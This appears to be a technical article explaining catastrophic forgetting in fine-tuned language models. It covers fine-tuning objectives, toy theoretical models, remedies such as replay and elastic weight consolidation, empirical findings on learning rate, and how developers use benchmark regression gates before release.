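# Catastrophic Forgetting in Fine-Tuned Language Models and Benchmark Regression Gates

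## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the benchmark comparison before release

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies and researchers use it to make a general model better at one job, such as answering a shop's customers or solving competition mathematics. It can also make the model worse at things the new data didn't cover, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Developers check for it by running general benchmarks, which are fixed public tests of broad ability, before and after fine-tuning. Under a rule called a regression gate, the developer keeps the old model if the scores fall by more than a set amount.

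Why would training a model on refund requests change its answers about chemistry? And when a fine-tuned model passes the gate, how much does the developer know about what the model has lost?

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The teaching slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* use the example of the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by the start of an answer, "Charles". The most probable next token may well be "Darwin". The program adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

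The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, and a current model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that some continuations become more probable and others less. Answers about chemistry and answers about refunds depend on many of the same weights, so an adjustment for one subject can disturb the other.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts together with the answers the model ought to give, and training raises the probability of those answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the quantity that SFT minimises as

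$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_β is the outside source of the answers, perhaps human writers or another model. SFT trains the model to give these answers, even if it would almost never have produced some of them itself.

On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) starts from answers the model has just produced itself. A reward grades each one, for instance 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and training minimises

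$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)]$$

The factor A, the "advantage", measures how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers that score better than the others more probable and answers that score worse less probable. SFT has no equivalent mechanism for making worse answers less probable.

Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, trains the model directly on these pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model.

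LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits which numbers training can change, and a developer can combine it with any of these objectives. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the frozen matrix, so only 65,536 numbers change during training. The original weights remain intact on disk, but the fine-tuned model still uses the addition in every answer.

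### From addition facts to language models

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen single-digit addition facts that involve the number one, then on the seventeen that involve two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by fifteen rounds the network got none of the ones right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually, and the effect was named "catastrophic" because of this contrast with human memory.

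*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. More oddly, the networks did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on, and sometimes got worse.

French describes training as movement through the space of possible weight settings. The network first finds a point that works for the old facts. Training on new facts moves it to a point that works for those, but nothing in the procedure requires the new point to work for the old facts as well. He attributes the forgetting to shared weights, which also let a network generalise to inputs it has not seen.

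Researchers disagreed early on about how to measure forgetting. The first studies counted an old item as forgotten if the network's output strayed too far from the answer it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old items. It often relearned them very quickly, even after completely failing the first kind of test, though later work found deeper losses in some cases. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Here, "forgetting" means any drop in performance after fine-tuning, whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights.

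Larger networks did not make the problem disappear. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Tang, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned language models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. The models got much better at the task, but a fine-tuned model replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, recognised 99.6% of non-food queries as such before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards.

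Across 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, most of them popular downloads specialised in mathematics or coding, Tang and colleagues found that scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. Some of that drop reflects changes in how the models respond more than lost knowledge. The nutrition models, for example, answered non-English queries in the user's language 77.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.9% after, a change that can occur without any loss of knowledge about food.

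Losses can be even larger. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), SFT on one kind of synthetic mathematics problem raised a three-billion-parameter model's score on that task from 18.4% to 100%. Its score fell from 41.9% to 3.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 73.8% to 1.2% on HumanEval, a programming test. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Since the model scored well below that, it had probably largely stopped giving replies that a grader could read as answers.

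Fine-tuning need not cause heavy forgetting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller training steps avoid much of the damage while teaching the new skill almost as well, although no method they tried removed the trade-off entirely.

How broadly to define forgetting is also debatable. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) counts any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability in following instructions. It classes a loss of 1% to 5% of the original score as "minor", and only a loss of more than 20% as "catastrophic".

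### The benchmarks

A few general benchmarks recur throughout the research on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, measured forgetting in language models by the drop in scores on six of them: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, WinoGrande and HumanEval.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects |
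| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder questions of the same type, with up to ten options |
| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems at grade-school level |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a ban on capital letters |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass automatic tests |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of an everyday description |
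| WinoGrande | Work out which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating popular misconceptions |

### A regression gate, step by step

Suppose a furniture retailer fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 of its own customer-service conversations. Supervisors accepted 61% of the model's draft replies before fine-tuning and now accept 83%. The retailer wants to release the new model but worries about what else has changed.

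The retailer first chooses a reference model, which the fine-tuned model, called the candidate, has to match. The reference can be the model before fine-tuning or the model currently in service. These are the same when a model already in use is fine-tuned for the first time. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release procedure in which the developer keeps an exact copy of the model in service, so that there is always a safe model to return to.

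The retailer next chooses the benchmarks and the tolerance, which is the largest loss it will accept. It picks MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to reject training methods that damaged general ability. It sets the tolerance at 3 points on each benchmark, while the gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) allows 5. Zhang and colleagues require the developer to settle these choices before seeing any results from the release test, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough for the model to pass.

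Points and percentages are easy to confuse when comparing benchmark scores. A fall from 72 to 70 is a loss of 2 points, or 2.8% of the original score. A fall from 20 to 18 is also a loss of 2 points, but it is 10% of the original score.

The retailer then runs both models on the same questions, with the same prompt wording, limit on answer length, degree of randomness in choosing tokens, and method of extracting the final answer from the reply. These details can decide the result. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with versions trained further on program code. With a plain chat-style prompt, the specialised models appeared to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they put their answers inside code. When the prompt included worked examples of the expected format, they appeared to have forgotten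 much less. Identical settings are necessary for a fair comparison, but a prompt that suits one model better than the other can still distort it.

The retailer's results look like this:

| Benchmark | Reference model | Candidate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (1,000 questions) | 72.0% | 70.0% | −2.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.0% | 84.5% | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 78.0% | 75.5% | −2.5 |

No score has fallen by more than 3 points, so the candidate passes and the retailer releases it. If the tolerance had been 2 points, the IFEval result would have blocked the release. But if the retailer had applied the 2-point tolerance to the average of the three scores, the candidate would have passed, because the average fell by only 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues warn in particular that a serious loss on any one component can occur despite a good average.

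If a candidate fails, the reference model stays in service. The retailer may retrain and try again, but Zhang and colleagues treat that as a new attempt, which needs new test questions unless the developer planned for repeated attempts in advance. With enough attempts on the same questions, a bad candidate will pass by luck. The requirement for new questions is awkward to meet with public benchmarks, whose questions are fixed.

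### Lost and gained items

A score adds up many individual questions, and two models can reach similar scores by getting different ones right. For each question there are four possibilities, which Harmon and colleagues count separately. The retailer's 1,000 MMLU questions might divide as follows:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model right** | 660 kept | 60 lost |
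| **Reference model wrong** | 40 gained | 240 never right |

The reference model answered 660 + 60 = 720 questions correctly, and the candidate 660 + 40 = 700. The net change, gained minus lost items as a share of all items, is (40 − 60) / 1,000, a fall of 2 points. The flip rate, the share of items gained or lost, is (60 + 40) / 1,000, or 10%. A candidate with 20 lost items and none gained would show the same 2-point fall. So would one with 200 lost and 180 gained, but its flip rate would be 38%, making it a very different model from the one the retailer started with.

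Harmon and colleagues argue that gains should not cancel losses in this way when a test measures knowledge, since recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Whether a loss matters depends on what the model is for. If 25 of the retailer's 60 lost questions concern law and its customers often ask about their warranty rights, then 40 gained questions in astronomy and world history do not help those customers. A gate based only on the total score would register just a small net change.

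However, 60 lost items need not mean 60 forgotten facts. With four options per question, the reference model will have guessed some answers correctly, and the candidate may have guessed wrong on those items. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such cases. Randomness in generating the replies also switches some answers between right and wrong. As Zhang and colleagues note, even two runs of the same weights can produce different scores, so a retailer that tested its original model against itself could also find lost and gained items. Statistical tests on the two counts can help judge whether the difference between 60 losses and 40 gains is larger than chance would explain.

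## Why narrow training changes unrelated answers, in theory and toy models

None of the retailer's 20,000 conversations is about chemistry, but training on them changes weights that the model also uses to answer chemistry questions. Researchers have studied this side effect in models small enough to follow it exactly, some with only two weights and others with two kinds of behaviour.

### The effect of a small change

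A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a task. Let L_old be the loss on the old task, w the list of all the weights, and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If the change is small, the new value of the old loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(w+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(w) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\, \Delta$$

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the old loss along each weight. H is the curvature matrix, which describes how quickly those slopes change as the weights move.

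If the model has fully learned the old task, its weights lie at the bottom of a valley in the old loss. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order term (the gradient times the change in weights) vanishes. The remaining term is half the change times the curvature times the change, which can't be negative at the bottom of a valley. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) uses this term to show that forgetting is at most half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared length of the change. A change of a given size therefore does less damage in a wide, flat valley than in a narrow one.

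Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, and then in another. Some networks learned the first task with settings that favour flat valleys in the loss, such as randomly switching off units during training. These networks scored 1.6 on the measure of forgetting, compared with 12.5 for networks that learned the first task without such settings. Both groups learned the second task in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far, and they rely on evidence that the loss of a large network is well behaved near a minimum.

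A language model that scores 72% on MMLU hasn't fully learned what MMLU tests. The slope need not be zero there, so the first-order term can be positive or negative. This is one way narrow training can improve an unrelated score.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each by one of two input numbers, and adds the results. The weights start at (1, 0). The old task has a single input, (1, 1), with target 1, and the model gets it right: 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. The new task also has a single input, (0, 1), with target 1, but the model outputs 0.

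Training on the new input changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input number that the weight multiplies. The first input number is 0, so the first weight never changes. The second weight rises until the new answer is right, and training ends with the weights at (1, 1).

| Weights | Output on the old input (target 1) | Output on the new input (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before training | 1 | 0 |
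| (1, 1), after training on the new input alone | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1), never reached | 1 | 1 |

The old answer is now wrong, even though the weights (0, 1) would have fitted both tasks. Forgetting therefore doesn't require a lack of capacity. Here it happened because training on the new input did not lower the first weight.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses the general case, in which a linear model has more weights than any one task requires and a single setting of the weights could solve all the tasks. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, ends at the solution of the new task nearest to its starting point. In the example, (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the start and (0, 1) at distance 1.41.

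The curvature formula gives the same answer. If the loss is half the squared error, the old task's curvature matrix is a 2×2 matrix of ones. The change that training made, (0, 1), raises the old loss by ½, which matches the loss from an output of 2 instead of 1. The change that would have reached the shared solution, (−1, 1), does not raise the old loss, because the fall in one weight cancels the rise in the other. This harmless change is longer than the harmful one, so distance in the weights does not reliably predict forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues report that RL settles on solutions near the starting model, they mean near in output probabilities.

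In a linear model, the amount of interference depends on how far the two inputs overlap. One training step changes the old output by the step size, times the error on the new input, times

$$x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}}$$

which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For (1, 1) and (0, 1) this is 1. For (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is 0, and training on one would leave the other alone. One might expect very similar tasks to interfere most, but Evron and colleagues found that after a single pass through two tasks, intermediate overlap is worst. If the inputs point in nearly the same direction, learning the first task has already taught the model most of the second, and little remains to change.

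Training on the old task again reverses some of the forgetting. If the two-weight model alternates between the old and new inputs, its output on the old input after successive rounds of new training is 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so the excess over the correct value of 1 halves each time. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero whenever a fixed set of such tasks keeps recurring, in a cycle or at random. If the sequence of tasks is unrestricted, they can construct cases in which forgetting stays close to its maximum.

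### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, the second weight starts to rise as before, but the output on the old input then exceeds 1. The error on that input pushes both weights down, including the first weight, which training on the new input alone never changes. Training on both inputs can settle only at (0, 1), and any positive proportion of old data eventually gets it there, though a small proportion takes longer.

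Replay requires the developer to have the old data. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that the amount of data to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model usually has no access to the original training data.

Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, replaces the old data with a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most to the old task. Training minimises

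$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

where θ_old,i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i is an estimate of how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of that weight. It comes from the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum equals the curvature but needs only first derivatives to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, stiffer where the old task is more sensitive.

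The varying stiffness was essential in their test on shuffled digit images. When the springs on every weight were equally stiff, the network kept much of its skill at the first task but couldn't properly learn the second. When F_i set the stiffness, it learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. Without the penalty, the total over all ten games never reached 1, because learning a new game destroyed the skill at the old ones. Agents with the penalty learned to play several of the games.

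The usual form of the method fails on the two-weight example because it uses a separate stiffness for each weight, and both come out as 1. With λ = 1, training stops at (1, ½), where the old output is 1.5 and the new output is ½, both wrong. A penalty that used the whole curvature matrix would also account for the old answer depending only on the sum of the weights. It would let one weight fall while the other rose, and training would reach (0, 1).

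*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this fuller form of the penalty and notes that practitioners often keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. The full matrix is too large for a language model, since a billion weights would require a billion billion entries. For image-generating models, the paper proposes keeping a single direction of curvature instead. That would be enough in the two-weight model, because the old loss curves in only one direction.

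*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty for two tasks, and that a later critic questioned using it for more than two.

### Old and new behaviour as a mixture

Weights are one way to describe forgetting. Another is to ignore them and consider only how often the model behaves in the old way or the new way. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, do this with a model that mixes two distributions of outputs:

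$$q_\beta(y) = \beta\,p_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$$

A share β of the model's outputs follows the old behaviour and the rest follows the new. In the simplest version, the model already reproduces both behaviours perfectly, and only β is left to learn. Ideally, β ends up equal to a chosen value α.

Training needs a measure of how far the model is from its target. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it gives different values in the two directions:

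$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference by where the samples come from. The forward divergence uses samples from the target, p, while the reverse divergence uses samples from the model itself. SFT minimises the forward divergence, because its examples come from outside the model.

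Suppose the examples show only new behaviour, and the model puts weight β on old behaviour. If old and new outputs never coincide, the forward divergence is log(1/(1−β)), which is 2.30 at β = 0.9, 0.69 at β = 0.5, and 0 at β = 0. Every reduction in β improves the fit because it leaves more probability for the examples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that even when the outputs overlap, the only optimum is β = 0, where the model drops the old behaviour completely despite having a perfect copy of it.

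The theorem describes the limit of training that runs indefinitely. When the two behaviours barely overlap, the pressure on the old behaviour's share is roughly proportional to that share, so the decline slows as the share shrinks. A real fine-tuning run stops long before the limit, and the theorem does not quantify how much of the old behaviour would remain at that point.

Replay changes the best β to exactly λ, the fraction of training examples that show the old behaviour. With 10% replay, a model that began with 90% old behaviour would end at 10%. Replay is less effective here than in the two-weight model, where any amount of it eventually restored the old answer in full.

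The difference arises because the mixture has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, as if every question could receive either. A real model can answer refund questions one way and chemistry questions another, so in principle it need not give up either behaviour. The mixture better describes cases where a model fails to keep the two apart, such as the nutrition model that answered a greeting with a carbohydrate value.

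RL corresponds to the reverse direction when the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let r be the reward, π_ref the starting model and τ the strength of the penalty. Maximising the average reward minus τ times KL(π‖π_ref) is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π\*), where

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

This target still contains the old behaviour. Suppose the starting model behaves in the old way 90% of the time, and new behaviour earns a reward of 1 while old behaviour earns 0. The target keeps 77% old behaviour with τ = 1, and about 6% with a weaker penalty of τ = 0.2. For a target that keeps a share α of old behaviour, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the reverse divergence is smallest at β = α.

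In these theorems, the old behaviour survives because the target includes it, not because of the reverse direction. The RL target contains both old and new behaviour, while the SFT target contains only the new. By the replay result, SFT on data with a share α of old examples would also end at β = α. The same paper analyses a method that samples from the model itself and favours high-reward outputs, and finds that it too can lose the old behaviour entirely if the penalty is too weak.

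Direction does affect how the model moves. In *Retaining by Doing*, which introduced the mixture picture, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated training with bell curves in place of behaviours. A model with a single bell curve had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one. When it had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new behaviour, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one in the forward direction and 0.70 in the reverse. A model with two bell curves could move one and leave the other in place. It lost 0.12 of the old overlap in the forward direction, and its old curve stayed largely intact in the reverse. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second case because they already have many distinct behaviours.

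Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan put an upper limit on the remaining disturbance. Let δ be the distance between the two curves in units of their width. If the old curve is already correct, the pressure on it under the reverse divergence falls at least as fast as e^(−δ²/8), apart from factors that grow more slowly. The exponential is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.01 at δ = 6.

A practical problem remains when the old behaviour is already rare. If it makes up 1% of the model's outputs, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none, and that training step then uses only examples of the new behaviour. If each sample has a 5% chance of being replaced by a stored example of the old behaviour, the chance of a batch containing none falls to about 2%.

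The penalty can't fully explain RL's behaviour in real models. When Chen and colleagues removed it from their language-model experiments, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same in most cases.

### Which strategies survive

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) brings prompts back into the theory. Its simplified model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, then uses it to produce an answer. A strategy is valid for a prompt if it is a suitable way to reach the correct answer.

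Suppose the model starts with the preferences below on a mathematics problem. Setting up an equation and checking cases are both valid approaches, but recalling a fact is not. The SFT example happens to check cases.

| Strategy | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Set up an equation | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Check cases one by one | 20% | 40% | 100% |

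RL rewards both valid strategies and keeps their original 3-to-2 ratio. SFT raises the probability of only the strategy in the example, and the other valid strategy disappears along with the invalid one. Cheng and colleagues prove that training ends in this pattern on every training prompt.

The effect reaches other prompts through overlap, much as in the two-weight model. Each prompt has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and the overlap c measures how far two prompts' features point the same way. With one training prompt x, the probability of strategy z on another prompt x′ becomes

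$$\pi_t(z|x') \propto \pi_0(z|x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z|x)}{\pi_0(z|x)}\right]^{c}$$

where π_0 is the model before training and π_t the model at time t. If c is 0.5 and training makes one strategy four times as likely relative to another on x, it becomes twice as likely relative to the other on x′. If c is 0, nothing changes.

Suppose a history question overlaps with the mathematics problem and has the same starting preferences, but requires recalling a fact. RL and SFT both eventually reduce its success rate to zero. RL does so because it has amplified every strategy that worked in training, and none of them works here. If the question required an equation instead, RL would raise its success rate from 30% to 60%, while SFT would still reduce it to zero.

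With many training prompts, RL is also more selective than the table suggests. A strategy's total support on a new prompt is the sum of that prompt's overlaps with the training prompts where the strategy is valid, and only the strategies with the most support survive. A strategy that works on half of the relevant training problems can therefore lose out to one that works on all of them.

The proof depends on strong assumptions:

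- The features stay frozen, so training can change which strategy a prompt calls up but not how the model represents the prompt.
- The features of different training prompts don't overlap with one another, although Cheng and colleagues say a weaker condition is enough.
- The model is flexible enough to fit the correct answers to every training prompt.
- Training proceeds in infinitely small steps until it converges.
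- In the RL case, the penalty for leaving the starting model is tiny but not zero. With no penalty at all, RL keeps only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

Full fine-tuning of a language model breaks the first assumption, since it changes the features too.

Cheng and colleagues also trained two real models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics. After SFT on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the strategies in those solutions were closer to what the smaller Qwen model already did, which would fit the theorem. However, both SFT models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test. As with the MMLU-Pro collapse described earlier, a score so far below chance suggests unreadable replies more than lost strategies.

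RL also caused losses. RL on the same mathematics problems reduced Qwen's score on a tool-calling test from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one case, Qwen's original reply was a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After RL, its reply made the same request, then added invented exchanges and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong.

Cheng and colleagues looked for changes in strategy directly by having another language model classify the methods in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after, as expected from the theory. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those methods may have been present but rare before RL, or RL may have produced new ones, which a fixed list of strategies can't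 represent.

### What a prediction would require

None of these models predicts which abilities a particular language model will lose, or by how much. To apply the curvature formula, the retailer would need to know the slope and curvature of the loss on chemistry questions, and how its refund data will change the weights. To use the mixture, it would have to decide which of the model's many behaviours count as "old". To apply the strategy theorem, it would need a list of strategies and a measure of how much refund prompts overlap with everything else customers might ask. Cheng and colleagues explain the opposite results for Qwen and Gemma after the fact, using differences between the starting models that they did not measure beforehand.

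Of these quantities, the retailer can obtain only the change in the weights exactly, and only after fine-tuning the model. By then, it can test the model on the chemistry questions and count the wrong answers directly.

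## How much supervised fine-tuning loses, and what sets the amount

Counting a model's wrong answers before and after fine-tuning measures how much it lost. To find out what determines the amount, researchers fine-tune several copies of a model, change one setting between copies, and run the same benchmarks on all of them. The settings they have studied most are learning rate, amount of training, model size, replay and LoRA.

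### Five tasks in a row

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind that compared different starting models. Open models with one to seven billion weights were fine-tuned on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying to emotional stories, working out what question a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines to given requirements. Training made three passes over 100,000 examples. The scores below are percentages from before the first task and after the last.

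| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading test before | Reading test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3 | 24.1 | 41.4 | 27.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The larger BLOOMZ model lost more on MMLU than the smaller one, and Luo and colleagues report that forgetting grew worse with size across the range they tested. But both BLOOMZ models ended close to the score expected from guessing, about 25%. The larger one started higher and so had more to lose, as the researchers suggest, which makes the result weak evidence that size increases forgetting.

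After training on the five tasks, Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, kept much more of its ability than LLaMA did. But BLOOMZ, which had also had general instruction training, lost more than plain BLOOM, though it started higher. Mixing general instructions into the new training data gave a clearer benefit. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8% with the five tasks alone, but only to 30% when the researchers added 10,000 general instructions.

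### The learning rate

Luo and colleagues trained all their models at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate scales every adjustment to the weights, so a higher rate means bigger steps. Lin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) noticed that many reports of severe forgetting came from experiments at 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁶. They also tried 1 × 10⁻⁶.

Their main dataset, MedCalc, has about 10,100 training examples. Each example gives a short patient note, asks for a clinical score or quantity, and provides an answer with its reasoning. The researchers measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. For each run, they kept the version of the model that did best on the medical task, as a developer would.

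| Model | MedCalc, low rate | MedCalc, high rate | General, low rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| Average | 53.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 38.1% |

Raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ improved the medical task score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. The models and data were the same, so the difference probably came from how the models were trained.

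Even at the low learning rate, fine-tuning seems to have lowered Gemma's general score by several points. When the researchers averaged its fine-tuned weights with its original ones, the score was 76.4%, nine points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning at that rate. But averaging also cut Gemma's MedCalc score from 55.9% to 25.7%.

A second dataset, ESCI, contains 49,000 pairs, each with a shopping query and a product. The model classifies the product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The low rate again gave the better balance when the training answers included reasoning, but the high rate did about as well when they contained only the label.

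### Hard tokens

Lin and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of answer by looking at individual tokens. SFT raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the effect is strongest on unlikely tokens. The value of 1 − p is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95, and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01.

Most tokens in the MedCalc answers are easy in this sense. The median token probability was close to 1 for all six models tested, even though they did poorly on the task. The hard tokens tended to come early in an answer or at specialised facts, such as the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg", which a model can hardly guess from the surrounding text. A page of reasoning contains more such tokens than a single label.

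The theory in the paper turns this into a limit on forgetting. Suppose training has to achieve a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, and λ is the size of each step, measured by how far it moves the model's output probabilities. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss on general text rises by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data, and above all on how strongly training pushes the hard tokens. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged, so even tiny steps carry no guarantee of zero forgetting. A companion result gives the largest step that keeps forgetting within a chosen limit. It is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example. If leaving out the reasoning cuts the hard tokens from 16 to 4, the safe step doubles.

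These are upper limits, and real forgetting can be far below them. They do suggest a remedy, which Lin and colleagues call token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR). It multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by

$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

With τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01, the lowest weight the method allows. Low-probability tokens therefore count for little at first and more as the model learns them. The method resets τ for every batch, using the median of the answers' average losses. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never scored above 21.7% on MedCalc at the high learning rate, compared with 58.3% when τ could change.

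At the high learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. But ordinary SFT at the low rate reached 69.2% with almost the same medical score. At the low rate, TALR raised the general score by 2.5 points and lowered the medical score by 3.3, so whether it helped depends on which matters more. Lin and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate first. They lost access to the computers needed to compare the remedies on more datasets, and they offer no rule for choosing the best rate in advance.

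### Losses in one ability and not another

*Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (Mai, 2025) used QLoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. QLoRA is LoRA with the frozen weights stored at lower precision to save memory.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.5% | 3.7% |
| HellaSwag | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| MMLU, computer science only | 47% | 34% |

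A gate that used only HellaSwag would have passed this model. HellaSwag has the model choose among given endings, whereas GSM8K requires it to write out a calculation, where one mistake can make the answer wrong. Many Alpaca answers are short, so the model may have learned to reply without working through the steps. The GSM8K score above comes from a lenient grader that takes the last number in the reply as the answer, regardless of format. It would still mark a reply wrong if other numbers followed the right answer. Mai's scores alone don't show whether the lower GSM8K score comes from weaker arithmetic or from a change in how the model writes its replies.

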